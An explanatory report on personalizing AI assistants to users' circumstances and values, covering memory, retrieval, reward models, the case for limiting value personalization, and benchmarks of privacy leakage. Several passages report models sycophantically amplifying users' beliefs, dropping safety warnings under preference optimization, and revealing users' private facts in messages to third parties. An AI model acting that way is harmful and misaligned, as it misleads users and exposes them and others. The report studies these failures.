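# The risks of personalizing AI to a user's circumstances and to a user's values

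## Two kinds of personalization and how assistants carry them out

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you*, define personalization as a process by which a system adapts its behavior to information that it has, or can infer, about an individual user. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue whatever text they receive. Without information about the user, a model cannot tell one person from another, so two people who type the same question get the same general sort of answer. Most products supply this information along with the question rather than during training, and it shifts the answer away from the generic one.

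The information can concern almost anything, but this report distinguishes two kinds of personalization. *Personalization to circumstances* adapts answers to facts about the user's situation, such as health, work, income, family or place. *Personalization to values* makes answers reflect the user's moral, political or religious commitments.

### One user, two questions

A hypothetical user is a nurse with diabetes who works nights at a small rural hospital. She opposes vaccine mandates because she believes nobody should make a medical decision for another competent adult. Her night work, diabetes and rural location are circumstances, while her opposition to mandates is a value.

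Suppose she asks an assistant when she should eat. A generic answer spaces three meals across the day, which is of little use to someone who sleeps through most of it. An assistant that personalizes to her circumstances would suggest eating the main meal before her shift and a smaller one in the middle of it, and checking her glucose before the long drive home. It would also tell her to work out with her doctor when to take any medication on the new schedule. It might propose food she can bring from home, since no shop nearby is open at four in the morning. Knowing her view of mandates would not improve this answer.

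She then asks whether hospitals should require their staff to get vaccinated, and both kinds of personalization can change the answer. An answer adapted to her circumstances can explain what such a rule would mean for a nurse, how diabetes affects the risk from the relevant infections, and what losing the job would involve when the next hospital is an hour away. It can still give the arguments for and against mandates the same weight that anyone else would get. An answer adapted to her values changes those weights, starting from bodily autonomy and treating coercion as a serious harm that a gain in public health has to outweigh. If she wants a recommendation, she gets one that a person with her priorities could accept.

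The two kinds of personalization differ in how the assistant uses a piece of information as much as in what the information is about. The nurse's opposition to mandates is also a fact about her, and an assistant that uses it only to guess that she would like to know the deadline for exemption requests is treating it much like a circumstance. Personalization to values also does not have to mean agreement. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) propose a method for adapting answers to a user's stable values. They state that the aim is for the priorities in an answer to match the user's, not to maximize agreement with what the user decides. An assistant with this aim could tell the nurse that resigning in protest would take away much of the independence she prizes.

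*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example, in which two users ask "What happens after death?" One receives an account of how brain activity and organ function cease, and the other receives Christian teaching and words of comfort from the Gospel of John. Few questions divide people so openly, but conflicts between values are common in ordinary requests for advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found value conflicts, as they define them, in 25% of the requests for personal advice.

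Some statements carry information about both a user's circumstances and their values. An assistant that responds to "I keep kosher" only by leaving pork and shellfish out of recipes has adapted to a circumstance. But the statement also suggests a religious commitment, which could influence later answers about assisted dying or how to spend a Saturday. "I'm vegetarian", a common example in writing about AI assistants, may reflect a doctor's advice or a conviction about animals, and the assistant can't tell which from the wording alone.

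A model with no information about the nurse's politics might still guess at them from her rural location and hospital job. Poole and Jahanbakhsh keep value profiles apart from demographic data partly because methods based on group membership assume that members of a group think alike. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) raises the same difficulty for language, because it is unclear whether the language a user writes in implies anything about their values, and so whether the answer should change at all.

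### Style, and the trouble with the word "context"

Many of the preferences that people give an assistant are about style, such as short answers, a formal tone or bullet points, rather than their circumstances or values. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) lists style preferences separately from values and from knowledge about the user. In an example from Guan and colleagues' survey, two users ask about gene editing. One gets clinical figures and a discussion of off-target effects, and the other gets a comparison with an eraser that corrects mistakes in a recipe. Both learn that the technique is promising and that its safety remains uncertain. Style is not entirely separate from circumstances, though, because how much technical detail suits a reader depends partly on their training and occupation.

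Designers can build the separation into a system. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), on tools that help researchers search the literature, uses a profile with one heading for a researcher's writing style and another for their positions, including ethical, political and philosophical commitments. ChatGPT has a "personality" setting with options such as "Professional" and "Cynical", and its maker, OpenAI, says the choice affects the assistant's style and tone but not its abilities or safety rules. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*, also treats an assistant's human-like manner separately from its adaptation to an individual. However, a system can predict political views and health conditions from seemingly innocuous preferences, including preferences about communication style, according to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized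 Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026).

Some sources call personalization to circumstances "context-based personalization". This report uses "circumstances" because "context" already has two other meanings in this field. For developers, the context window is the text that a model can take in at one time. In privacy theory, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of *contextual integrity* uses "context" to mean a social setting, such as a clinic or a workplace, whose norms determine which flows of information are proper. The nurse's blood sugar reading is a circumstance that may be in the model's context window and may also pass from the context of her clinic into the context of her job.

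### How the information reaches the model

The simplest way to personalize ChatGPT is to write *custom instructions* in the settings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* explains that these can contain anything users would like the assistant to consider and that they apply to all of a user's chats. Developers who build software on the company's models get a similar effect from the system message, which is text the model receives before the conversation. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) suggests including the user's role at work, which is a circumstance, and tone and preferred format, which are style, but the nurse could also add a line about mandates.

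*Memory* spares her the writing. While she chats, or after she finishes, the product picks out statements worth keeping: "works night shifts", "has diabetes", "opposes vaccine mandates". It saves them as text. When she opens a new conversation, the product puts the saved text in front of her question, and the model answers the two together. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a set of tests for assistants with memory, write this down compactly. Let M_u = {m_1, …, m_n} be the saved statements about user u, and let q be the new question. The prompt is then

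p = [M_u ‖ q],

where the double bar means joining two pieces of text. The model, f_θ, produces an answer y from p. The symbol θ stands for the model's learned parameters, and it has no subscript u. Every user has the same model, and whatever is personal about the answer must come in through p. Removing M_u leaves a *stateless model*, one that answers without any memory of the user, and comparing its answers with those of the same model with memory isolates the effect of the saved text.

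In a demonstration from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement of a newer memory system, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, the assistant gives a long checklist covering several brands of camera, housing and flash. With the extra text from memory, it names the camera, the housing and both flash models the user owns and recommends one particular trigger. Personalization to circumstances is least controversial in cases like this.

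An assistant's memory may be a rewritten version of what someone said rather than a transcript. OpenAI's newer system works in the background across many conversations and updates what it has saved, so it later records a planned July trip to Singapore as one the user has taken. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes Claude's memory as individual topics that the assistant saves during the chat. Akbulut and colleagues gave one group of participants an assistant with running summaries of earlier sessions, and another group an assistant with a persona that a model had written from a questionnaire. The model might turn a score of four out of five into "often stays on task". Both the summaries and the personas went into the system prompt. Each rewriting is an interpretation and can be wrong. If the nurse remarks that nobody will force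 her to have an injection, the assistant might save this as "skeptical of vaccines", which is a different opinion from the one she holds.

After a few years of use, a person's history contains far more than any one question needs. Products therefore use *retrieval*, which selects part of the stored material for the question at hand. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected applications such as Gmail, but according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it searches for relevant material only when this is likely to improve the answer. A common method converts the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The system then measures how closely each passage's list points in the same direction as the question's (their cosine similarity) and puts the closest few passages in the prompt. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and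 colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a user's past ratings of answers and retrieves the three closest. For the question about meals, a good search would return the diabetes and the night shifts but not the mandates. However, similarity in meaning is only an approximate guide to whether a fact should affect the answer.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh built a selection step specifically for values. A user first fills in a 57-item questionnaire, which yields a score u_v for each of 19 basic values in a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The scores are relative to the person's own average, so a negative score marks a value that matters less to her than most. For each question, a language model then rates how far each value is at stake, with r_v equal to 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies the two,

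s_v = u_v · r_v,

and keeps the two values with the highest products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nurse scores 1.4 on freedom of action, 0.8 on caring for those close to her and −0.5 on the security of society, and that the question about mandates gets relevance ratings of 1, 0.5 and 1 for these. The products are 1.4, 0.4 and −0.5. The prompt would ask the model to align its recommendation with freedom of action and with care, and it would mark the security of society as a low priority for this user. If the question about meals rates zero on all 19 values, the system leaves the answer alone.

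Custom instructions, memory and retrieval all supply text that accompanies the user's question. Each can therefore carry information about circumstances, values or both in the same way. To treat the two kinds differently, developers have to add a step that sorts them, and that step may use other categories. Anthropic, for instance, groups health, a circumstance, with religion and politics, which involve values, as sensitive topics.

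### Learning from one person's ratings

Training offers another route, one that changes more than the prompt. It depends on a *reward model*, a model whose job is to score answers as a person would. To build one, developers show people a prompt x with two possible answers and ask which is better. They then fit a scoring function r(x, y) so that the probability of a person preferring answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ is

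σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other has about an 88% chance. Developers train the assistant to write answers that score well, or they have it write several answers and keep the one that scores highest.

The usual reward model pools everybody's choices, which erases individual differences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. With opinion evenly split, the best fit gives each answer a one-half probability of being preferred. This requires equal scores, so the model ranks neither answer higher and satisfies neither user. With a 70–30 split, the best fit scores the majority's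 choice higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, for every user, including those in the minority. Dong and colleagues note that developers commonly take a majority vote before training, in which case the dissenting choices never reach the model.

To fix this, developers can make the score depend on the user, so that r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, u). Dong and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Developers can train a separate reward model for each person on that person's ratings alone, which should work well given enough ratings. They can also train one shared model and add the user's identifier to the prompt, or have the model learn a list of numbers for each user along with what users have in common. An answer on mandates that begins with autonomy would then score higher for the nurse than one that begins with protecting patients, though the order might be reversed for a colleague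 on the same ward. Poole and Jahanbakhsh take an intermediate approach. They train a small add-on to the model for each of the 19 values, which users can share, and then apply the add-ons that fit the user and the question.

A rating does not record the reason for it. If the nurse prefers the shorter of two answers about meals, and the shorter one also mentions night shifts, her choice may reflect a taste for brevity or a fact about her job. Many comparisons can distinguish these reasons statistically, but the result is still a set of numbers with no label for style, circumstance or value. By contrast, she can find and delete a saved memory that reads "opposes vaccine mandates".

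A common view is that personalizing an assistant to a user's circumstances mainly threatens privacy, because the assistant must collect and keep intimate facts. On this view, personalizing to a user's values mainly risks hardening opinions, weakening the model's safety behavior, and creating echo chambers, where people mostly meet views like their own and so those views go unchallenged.

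## The argument for treating the two kinds differently

This view of the hazards suggests letting assistants adapt to a user's circumstances under ordinary privacy controls, but restricting how far they adapt to the user's values. That policy makes sense only if each kind of personalization has its own main hazard and the hazards differ in a way that justifies different rules. Much of the support for these claims comes from theory and from lists of possible harms that researchers compiled partly by analogy with social media and recommender systems.

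### Which risks go with which kind

A 2023 preprint by Kirk and colleagues, which appeared before ChatGPT had a memory, distinguishes three types of personalization. *Value personalization* adapts a model to the user's ideology or values. *Preference personalization* adapts it to narrower tastes in communication, such as length and formality. *Knowledge personalization* means the model retains and uses information about the user. Most circumstances fall under this third type. Examples include a patient's medical history, a client's budget and the jurisdiction in which someone needs legal advice.

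Kirk and colleagues list eleven risks in their preprint, six to individuals and five to society. They write that the risk to privacy "underpins all of the potential impacts", because no system can personalize anything without collecting data. A questionnaire about moral priorities creates this risk just as a medical history does, although they consider the risk especially severe in fields such as healthcare. They don't divide the risks as the common view would, with privacy under knowledge and biased beliefs and polarization under values.

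The risk of profiling they describe, in which a system makes simplifying assumptions about a person, directly connects the two kinds of personalization. They cite a system that built numerical value profiles from people's statements. It took "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker valued benevolence, and a remark about making a daughter sleep in her own bed as a sign of valuing power and conformity. In both cases the system inferred someone's values from a fact about their family.

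Kirk and colleagues attribute bias reinforcement to a user's prior knowledge as well as to revealed preferences, and describe two ways it can happen. Users rate only the answers they see, so a system that learns from the ratings tends to produce more of the same. Models also tend to accept the assumptions in a question and repeat the user's opinions. Neither process requires the system to store a statement of the user's values. Suppose the nurse's assistant remembers that one of her colleagues fell ill after a vaccination, and begins every later answer about vaccine safety with that episode. The memory records an event at work, but it could distort what she believes about vaccines. The preprint's account of polarization also covers both kinds, since a personalized model might entrench "individual biases, knowledge or worldviews."

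*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, separates the benefits more clearly by type. It lists respect for a user's values as a separate benefit, which the preprint included under general utility. It doesn't separate the risks by type, but it connects some of them to how a system learns. Profiling and invasions of privacy are more likely when the system infers traits from conversation, while explicit ratings do more to reinforce selection bias. On this account, guessing a user's political opinion is a privacy problem, and a long series of meal plan ratings could narrow what the nurse sees.

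Other lists also combine the risks. Guan and colleagues group leaked preferences, phishing messages based on a stolen profile, and reinforced bias as risks to individuals. The Future of Privacy Forum includes exposed data and filter bubbles in one list of personalization's dangers. These lists don't refute the common view, because it concerns the main hazard of each kind of personalization, which depends on how likely and how severe the harms are. Kirk and colleagues explicitly decline to rank their risks by likelihood or severity, and they describe much of their preprint as informed speculation.

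### A reconstruction in five premises

The argument for different rules tends to appear in parts. The version below is reconstructed from the claims of several authors, none of whom should be assumed to endorse all of it.

1. The main hazard of personalizing to circumstances is loss of privacy.
2. That hazard falls mostly on the user, who can consent to the use of the information, inspect it and delete it.
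3. The main hazards of personalizing to values are distorted beliefs and weaker safety behavior, such as refusing fewer dangerous requests or leaving out warnings.
4. These hazards reach third parties, so the user's consent does not settle whether to accept them.
5. Developers can separate the two kinds in practice.

Conclusion: developers should allow personalization to circumstances and limit personalization to values.

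The journal article by Kirk and colleagues comes close to the first two premises when it suggests that users might have complete freedom over reading complexity, style and "memory retainers", since these create few risks to others. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) contains an early statement of premise 3. It warns that extreme customization could enable malicious uses and produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". For premise 4, the preprint by Kirk and colleagues describes polarization as a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction.

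*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, by Cristina Gârbacea, comes nearest to this conclusion. Gârbacea would let models adapt style and technical level freely, require safeguards on value-laden topics, and keep factual accuracy and protection against harm to third parties the same for everyone, because style mainly affects the user, while false or dangerous content also affects others. But the category that requires safeguards also includes sensitive content and vulnerable people, so it could cover both the nurse's diabetes and her opinion of mandates. Gârbacea also favors personalization overall and regards its dangers as manageable.

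*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) distinguishes personal information by how sensitive it is. Preferences about tone, length and formatting are often safe to remember, but health information and inferences about politics or religion need stronger consent and deletion controls. The nurse's diabetes and her opposition to mandates would then both need the stronger controls.

### Privacy and the user's consent

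Premise 1 leaves out harms that can occur even if nobody else sees the information. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a set of tests for personalized systems, identifies the main risk as "over-personalization", meaning using true personal information in ways that feel invasive, awkward, repetitive or socially inappropriate. An assistant that brings up the nurse's diabetes while helping her with a wedding toast has not revealed it to anyone. One could still call this a privacy harm in Nissenbaum's sense, because the fact has left the setting where it belonged. But that defends the premise by stretching "privacy" to cover a fault that better security would not fix.

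Knowing a user's circumstances might affect safety as well as privacy. A model that knows a user is a nurse with diabetes might answer her question about lethal doses of insulin more readily, because it assumes she is asking for professional or medical reasons. If she were suicidal, the resulting harm would have little to do with who can see her data. Researchers can test for this effect by asking the model the same question with and without the remembered facts.

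Premise 2 has a different problem, because a user's memories contain facts about other people. The nurse may mention a colleague's drinking or her sister's miscarriage, and neither the colleague nor the sister has consented to a record or can inspect it. The conversation is often about such details. OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* (2025) suggests customizing ChatGPT when caring for an elderly family member, and useful advice would depend on the relative's condition.

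A defender of the premise can reply that people have always discussed their relatives with doctors and friends, and that a note exposes the relative very little if the assistant uses it only to answer its own user. This seems right for ordinary advice. The reply is weaker when a company keeps the note for years, because thieves or the police may obtain it, and weaker still when the assistant can send messages. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a system that includes a person's health status in a message to a work colleague.

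Deletion is also less certain than Premise 2 implies. The Forum warns that deletion may fail or cover only some of the data, and that it is difficult once a model has been trained on the data. Kirk and colleagues doubt that users could enforce a right to be forgotten against a large, opaque model. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for saved text than for training data, whether the information concerns a user's circumstances or values. Records of deployed products can show how well deletion works.

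Values are sensitive data, as health is. An employer who learned of the nurse's views on mandates could hold them against her, and European data protection law gives special protection to both beliefs and health. This may be another reason to limit how far AI is personalized to a user's values, but privacy gives no reason to treat the two kinds differently. If consent and deletion are enough to protect information about her diabetes, they are also enough to protect her views on mandates, so the case for a stricter rule for values has to rest on premises 3 and 4.

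### Beliefs, safety and other people

Fears about distorted beliefs predate chatbots. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) describes two that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised about media that readers can filter. People who never meet opposing opinions may drift toward extremes, and a society without shared experiences may become less cohesive. It also reports sceptics' replies that people do come across material outside their comfort zones, and that before the web they could choose newspapers and radio stations that matched their views.

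This reply applies only in part to assistants. A news feed selects articles that other people wrote, and the opponents' own articles still exist elsewhere. An assistant writes the answer, so if the nurse asks for the best case for mandates, it could tailor that case to her as well. Gârbacea makes the related point that language models help analyze and synthesize information as well as find it. But the nurse can simply ask an assistant for the other side, which few people can do with a feed. Finding out which of these differences matters more requires studies with people.

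Premise 3 also has to allow for personalization to values that doesn't distort anything, since an assistant can start from the nurse's priorities and still report the infection rates correctly. The premise is strongest when an assistant adapts its factual claims as well as the weight it gives to arguments. Researchers can test for this by telling a model the user's politics and then asking it factual questions.

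The safety half of the premise is easier to see in a formula. Guan and colleagues represent a user's overall judgment of an answer y in a context c as

R^u(y|c) = (p^u)ᵀ r(y|c).

Here r(y|c) lists the answer's ratings on several dimensions, and p^u lists the user's stance on each, from −1 for strong dislike to 1 for strong liking. The formula multiplies each rating by the matching stance and adds the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user's stance is 0.8 on practical detail and −0.5 on safety warnings. An answer that rates 0.6 for detail and 0.9 for warnings scores 0.48 − 0.45 = 0.03. The same answer without warnings scores 0.48, so a system that simply maximizes this score will drop them.

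Optimizing for a user's preferences without limit is dangerous, so Guan and colleagues give helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness precedence and let the system pursue personal preferences only within those limits. If a user dislikes warnings, the danger is the same whatever the reason. One person may object to them as paternalistic, which reflects a value, and another may find them tedious, which is a matter of style. A rule about values alone would therefore miss part of the danger. Training experiments can show whether the limits hold in practice.

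If personalization to values distorts the nurse's beliefs, it could also harm her patients. She might underestimate the chance of passing on an infection, and they never agreed to that risk. This is the reasoning behind premise 4, and it has a precedent in John Stuart Mill's harm principle. Kirk and colleagues point out that the principle could permit personalization for the sake of self-determination as long as it harms nobody else.

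The obvious objection is that a partisan magazine can influence a nurse too, and liberal societies let readers choose whether to subscribe. But anybody can read and criticize the magazine, while normally only the nurse sees the assistant's answers. A single company's design decision can also affect hundreds of millions of people. These differences justify some concern about third parties, but they don't by themselves justify limiting how far an assistant adapts to a user's values. The preprint by Kirk and colleagues mentions a narrower remedy, in which a personalized model might have to present several viewpoints on contentious topics, such as whether to legalize cannabis. The nurse could still get a recommendation that reflects her priorities.

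Effects on third parties don't cleanly separate the two kinds of personalization either, since the colleague whose drinking is recorded in the nurse's saved memories is also a third party. Evidence can show how far each kind of harm spreads, but measurements alone won't answer the moral question of whether the user's consent is enough to justify it.

### Whether developers can keep the two apart

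A rule that treats circumstances and values differently needs some way to tell them apart, and deleting explicit statements of belief may not be enough. Guan and colleagues illustrate personalized alignment with a user who has an MBA and five years of consulting experience. From this background, reading habits and past questions, the system infers that the user prefers practical explanations to theory. This inference is harmless, but if a model inferred the nurse's politics in the same way, she might receive an answer adapted to values she never stated and may not hold.

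The best reply is that developers can apply the rule to the assistant's answers rather than to the information it stores. The assistant could remember everything but would have to give each side of a contested question the same weight for every user. Developers would then have to decide which questions count as contested, but they would no longer have to decide whether "I keep kosher" is a circumstance or a value.

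Experiments can test how well either approach works. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) varies a user profile and a memory in combination, and compares the gain in usefulness with unwanted changes in behavior. But a profile can include a user's job or their beliefs, so to test premise 5, researchers would have to supply circumstances without any stated values and see whether answers to political questions change.

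### The values in the default

If developers limit how far a model adapts to users' values, users get answers closer to the model's default, which somebody chose. OpenAI has said it aims to make models "as politically unbiased as possible by default", and in its published guidelines it told ChatGPT to assume an objective point of view. Critics of limits on personalization doubt that any default can be neutral. Even a balanced answer about public health mandates has to treat bodily autonomy either as a right or as one preference among others, and it has to rest on a choice of which outcomes to count. If the critics are right, a limit would impose the values of whoever made these choices, most heavily on the users who share them least.

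The way models have been trained gives some support to this objection. Kirk and colleagues describe ordinary training on human ratings as "implicit personalisation" to a small group of paid workers. Five contractors supplied half of the data for WebGPT, an early question-answering system from OpenAI, and about 20 workers supplied 80% of the data for an assistant from Anthropic. When asked what a wedding looks like, WebGPT prioritized Western and American customs. Guan and colleagues warn that centralized objectives may impose the model creators' values on everyone.

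Gârbacea also argues from Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea acknowledges that the theorem's formal conditions don't apply directly to the training of language models, and uses it only to motivate the claim that no way of combining differing preferences is value-neutral. Defaults may also influence people. Gârbacea cites research in which extensive use of language models was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Someone who thinks a question has a right answer would see a push toward neutrality as a distortion too.

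Defenders of a limit can accept all this and reply that a default need not be neutral to be preferable. Outsiders can test a shared default, complain about it and compare it with the company's published rules, which is much harder to do with millions of private variants. Personalization doesn't remove the designers' values either, because somebody still has to decide which values the system looks for and how it weighs them. This reply seems strong enough to defend common standards of accuracy and safety, but it is weaker for questions on which reasonable people disagree. On those questions, the limit has to be justified by evidence of harm, not by a claim that the default is neutral. OpenAI itself conceded in its 2023 post that it would fail its commitment to avoid "undue concentration of power" if it set all the bounds alone.

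Tailored and balanced answers may also conflict less than the argument suggests. Kirk and colleagues note that someone planning a wedding can want an assistant that knows their culture and also value a nuanced answer that describes alternatives. Gârbacea calls such wishes *meta-preferences*, meaning preferences about how a system should treat one's other preferences, and gives the wish to avoid filter bubbles as an example. The nurse might want a recommendation that takes her commitment to autonomy seriously, followed by the strongest case against it.

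Whether a system learns that a user wants to hear the other side depends on how it gathers information. She may sincerely want this and still give higher ratings, late at night after a shift, to answers that agree with her. Kirk and colleagues do not claim that personalized models give people what they would endorse on reflection, particularly when the models rely on implicit signals. She can write an instruction asking for both recognition and challenge, but a model trained on her ratings might learn only that she likes agreement.

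## Tests of whether models disclose what they remember

An assistant can damage a user's privacy, even if nobody steals its records, by disclosing private facts in messages it writes on the user's behalf. Researchers test for this by giving a model facts about an invented user, asking it to write to a landlord or an employer, and checking which facts end up in the message.

Many of these tests use contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, to decide which disclosures are wrong. Nissenbaum describes each flow by its subject, its sender, its recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which the recipient gets it. If the nurse's assistant sends her glucose readings to her doctor, the flow is appropriate, because the doctor needs them to treat her and has a duty of confidentiality. If it includes the same readings in a message to her landlord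 about the lease, it breaks the norms of renting, although the landlord may reasonably ask about her income. A fixed list of secret facts could not distinguish the two messages, because both contain the same readings.

### A test with 147 facts per user

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, applied this standard to assistants with memory. The researchers created ten synthetic users, starting from random details such as name, age and address. A language model then added facts about events in each person's life, such as a promotion or a spouse's infidelity, in areas including health, finance, housing and law. Each user had 147 facts on average. The researchers also wrote a list of tasks by hand, each with a recipient, such as applying to a bank officer for a loan, and used about 46 of them for each user.

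That makes more than 67,000 pairs of a fact and a task, too many to label by hand, so GPT-5 labeled them. It judged each pair from the perspective of three types of people from Alan Westin's privacy surveys: "fundamentalists", who distrust organizations that ask for their data, "pragmatists", who weigh risks against benefits, and the "unconcerned". It judged each pair ten times for each type, and the researchers kept a label only when all the judgments agreed. In an average task, the message needed about 7 facts and should have left out about 84. The remaining 56 or so did not count either way.

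The model under test received all of a user's facts, followed by the task, and wrote the message. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then identified the facts that the message stated in full. The study uses two measures:

- *Violation* is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once in a task where they did not belong, over a given number of attempts at each task.
- *Completeness* is the average share of the necessary facts that a message included.

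The two measures have to be used together, because a model can avoid every violation by writing nothing and can be perfectly complete by writing down all the information it has.

| Model | Violation, five attempts per task | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
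| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o revealed the least, but it also left out more than half of the facts its messages needed. Still, models do not have to disclose more to be useful. GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B included almost the same share of necessary facts, but Qwen-3 32B revealed nearly three times as many facts that did not belong.

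Some of the violations were serious. One message negotiating a lease told the landlord that the user's nursing license had been suspended. Another, meant to explain symptoms to an emergency room, listed legal fees and a withheld bonus.

### How small risks add up

With one attempt at a single task, GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of the protected facts. After 40 tasks the figure was 9.6%, and with five attempts at each task it reached 25.1%. If a model has probability p of revealing a fact in one draft, the probability that it reveals the fact at least once in n independent drafts is

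1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.05 and n = 5, this is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 40 drafts it is about 87%.

The formula applies to one fact at a time, and some facts leak more easily than others. If every fact had the same 9.6% chance of leaking in each round of 40 tasks, five rounds would reveal about 40% of them, well above the 25.1% that Mireshghallah and colleagues measured. The gap suggests that some facts leak repeatedly while others rarely do. The 25.1% figure overstates the risk for someone who sends only the first draft. For that person 9.6% is the better figure, although it would presumably keep rising after the fortieth task.

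GPT-5's violations also rose steadily when the researchers added facts to memory that did not belong in the message, while keeping the number of necessary facts constant. Its messages were no more complete. An assistant that remembers more about the nurse's life may therefore become less discreet without writing better messages.

### Why asking for privacy did not work

Mireshghallah and colleagues tried three prompts that told GPT-5 to be discreet. The strictest told it to include only the "absolute minimum" of facts and to put privacy above everything else. Stricter prompts reduced violations, but they also reduced completeness because the model simply wrote less.

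The prompts did not tell the model which facts a task required, and GPT-5 was poor at working this out. It could usually identify the right area of the user's life but had trouble choosing among the facts within it. For example, its messages to a financial aid office included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts and 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. The researchers suggest that training for helpfulness may contribute, since a model can appear helpful by sharing everything relevant. Having the model reason explicitly before answering worked better than stricter prompt wording. In a comparison of two versions of Qwen-3 30B, such reasoning reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness.

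These results have several limits. The users are synthetic, and GPT-5 produced the labels and was also one of the models tested, which may have favored it. DeepSeek-R1 counted only facts stated in full, not hints or partial disclosures. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and they received every memory at once, whereas many products retrieve a selection. Real memories do contain sensitive material, however. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that 28% of the ChatGPT memories it analyzed included personal data as European data protection law defines it.

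### Preferences in messages to other people

A stored preference can cause problems even when it isn't secret. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave models ten invented profiles, each with five preferences about how the assistant should write, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. The models then wrote formal messages for 39 combinations of recipient and task. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each preference suited each message, and the team kept only the cases where all three agreed.

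Gemini 3 Pro applied 88.7% of the suitable preferences and 86.5% of the unsuitable ones, so it barely distinguished between them. GPT-5.2 distinguished best, applying 87.3% of the suitable preferences and 41.0% of the unsuitable ones. In one loan application, a model greeted the bank officer as "Financial Wizard". All ten models could list the user's preferences when asked, so their errors came from misjudging when the preferences applied.

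Prompting helped more here than in CIMemories. When the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro to apply only preferences that suited the task, it applied 12.8% of the unsuitable ones and still applied 84.9% of the suitable ones. GPT-5.2 improved less and still applied 21.5% of the unsuitable ones. A likely reason prompting helped more is that the models had to sort only five preferences in clear-cut cases, while in CIMemories they had to sort dozens of facts that were all more or less related to the task.

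Proposals for limiting personalization usually leave style unrestricted, on the grounds that it mainly affects the user. BenchPreS suggests that this effect can be serious. A joke in a loan application, for example, reveals nothing private but could lead the lender to reject the application.

### Newer models and training

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2026 on routine requests, such as confirming a hotel booking or choosing a meal for a company dinner. Each invented user had one sensitive attribute, either a health condition, a religion or a financial difficulty. The researchers looked for disclosure only in tasks the model could complete without using that attribute.

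With an ordinary prompt, at least one of five replies named the attribute in 3.7% of cases for Gemini-3.8-Flash, the lowest rate, and 55.2% for Muse-Spark-1.3, the highest. Adding an instruction not to overshare cut the rate to below 1% for Gemini-3.8-Flash, GPT-6.1-Sol and Sonnet-5.5, and to 14.7% for Muse-Spark-1.3. The replies remained almost as useful. GPT-6.1-Sol met all of the user's relevant requirements in 94.8% of cases with the instruction and 95.1% without it.

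So a privacy prompt no longer has to make an assistant much less useful, at least for simple errands. The result does not show that newer models would do as well on CIMemories, because a hotel booking needs far fewer personal facts than a loan application, and the models had to protect only one sensitive attribute rather than dozens.

Developers can also train a model to be more selective. In the method described in *It Takes Two* (2026), a model learns from two versions of itself. It first explains why a task needs certain facts and why others should stay out of the message. One version, the teacher π_allow, then receives the reasons for including facts, and the other, π_disallow, receives the reasons for withholding them. Training adjusts the model π to minimize

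λ·D(π, π_allow) + (1 − λ)·D(π, π_disallow).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for the next word are from a teacher's, and λ sets the balance between the teachers. The ideal solution gives each word a probability proportional to

π_allow^λ · π_disallow^(1−λ).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose λ = 0.5 and the next word in the nurse's message to a hotel could be "insulin" or "refrigerator". One teacher gives "insulin" a probability of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.01, while both give "refrigerator" 0.3. The weight is √(0.4 × 0.01), or about 0.06, for "insulin" and √(0.3 × 0.3), or 0.3, for "refrigerator". A word gets a high weight only if neither teacher gives it a very low probability. When trained with λ = 0, the model learned only to withhold information and its messages became less useful, while with λ = 1 it disclosed too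 much.

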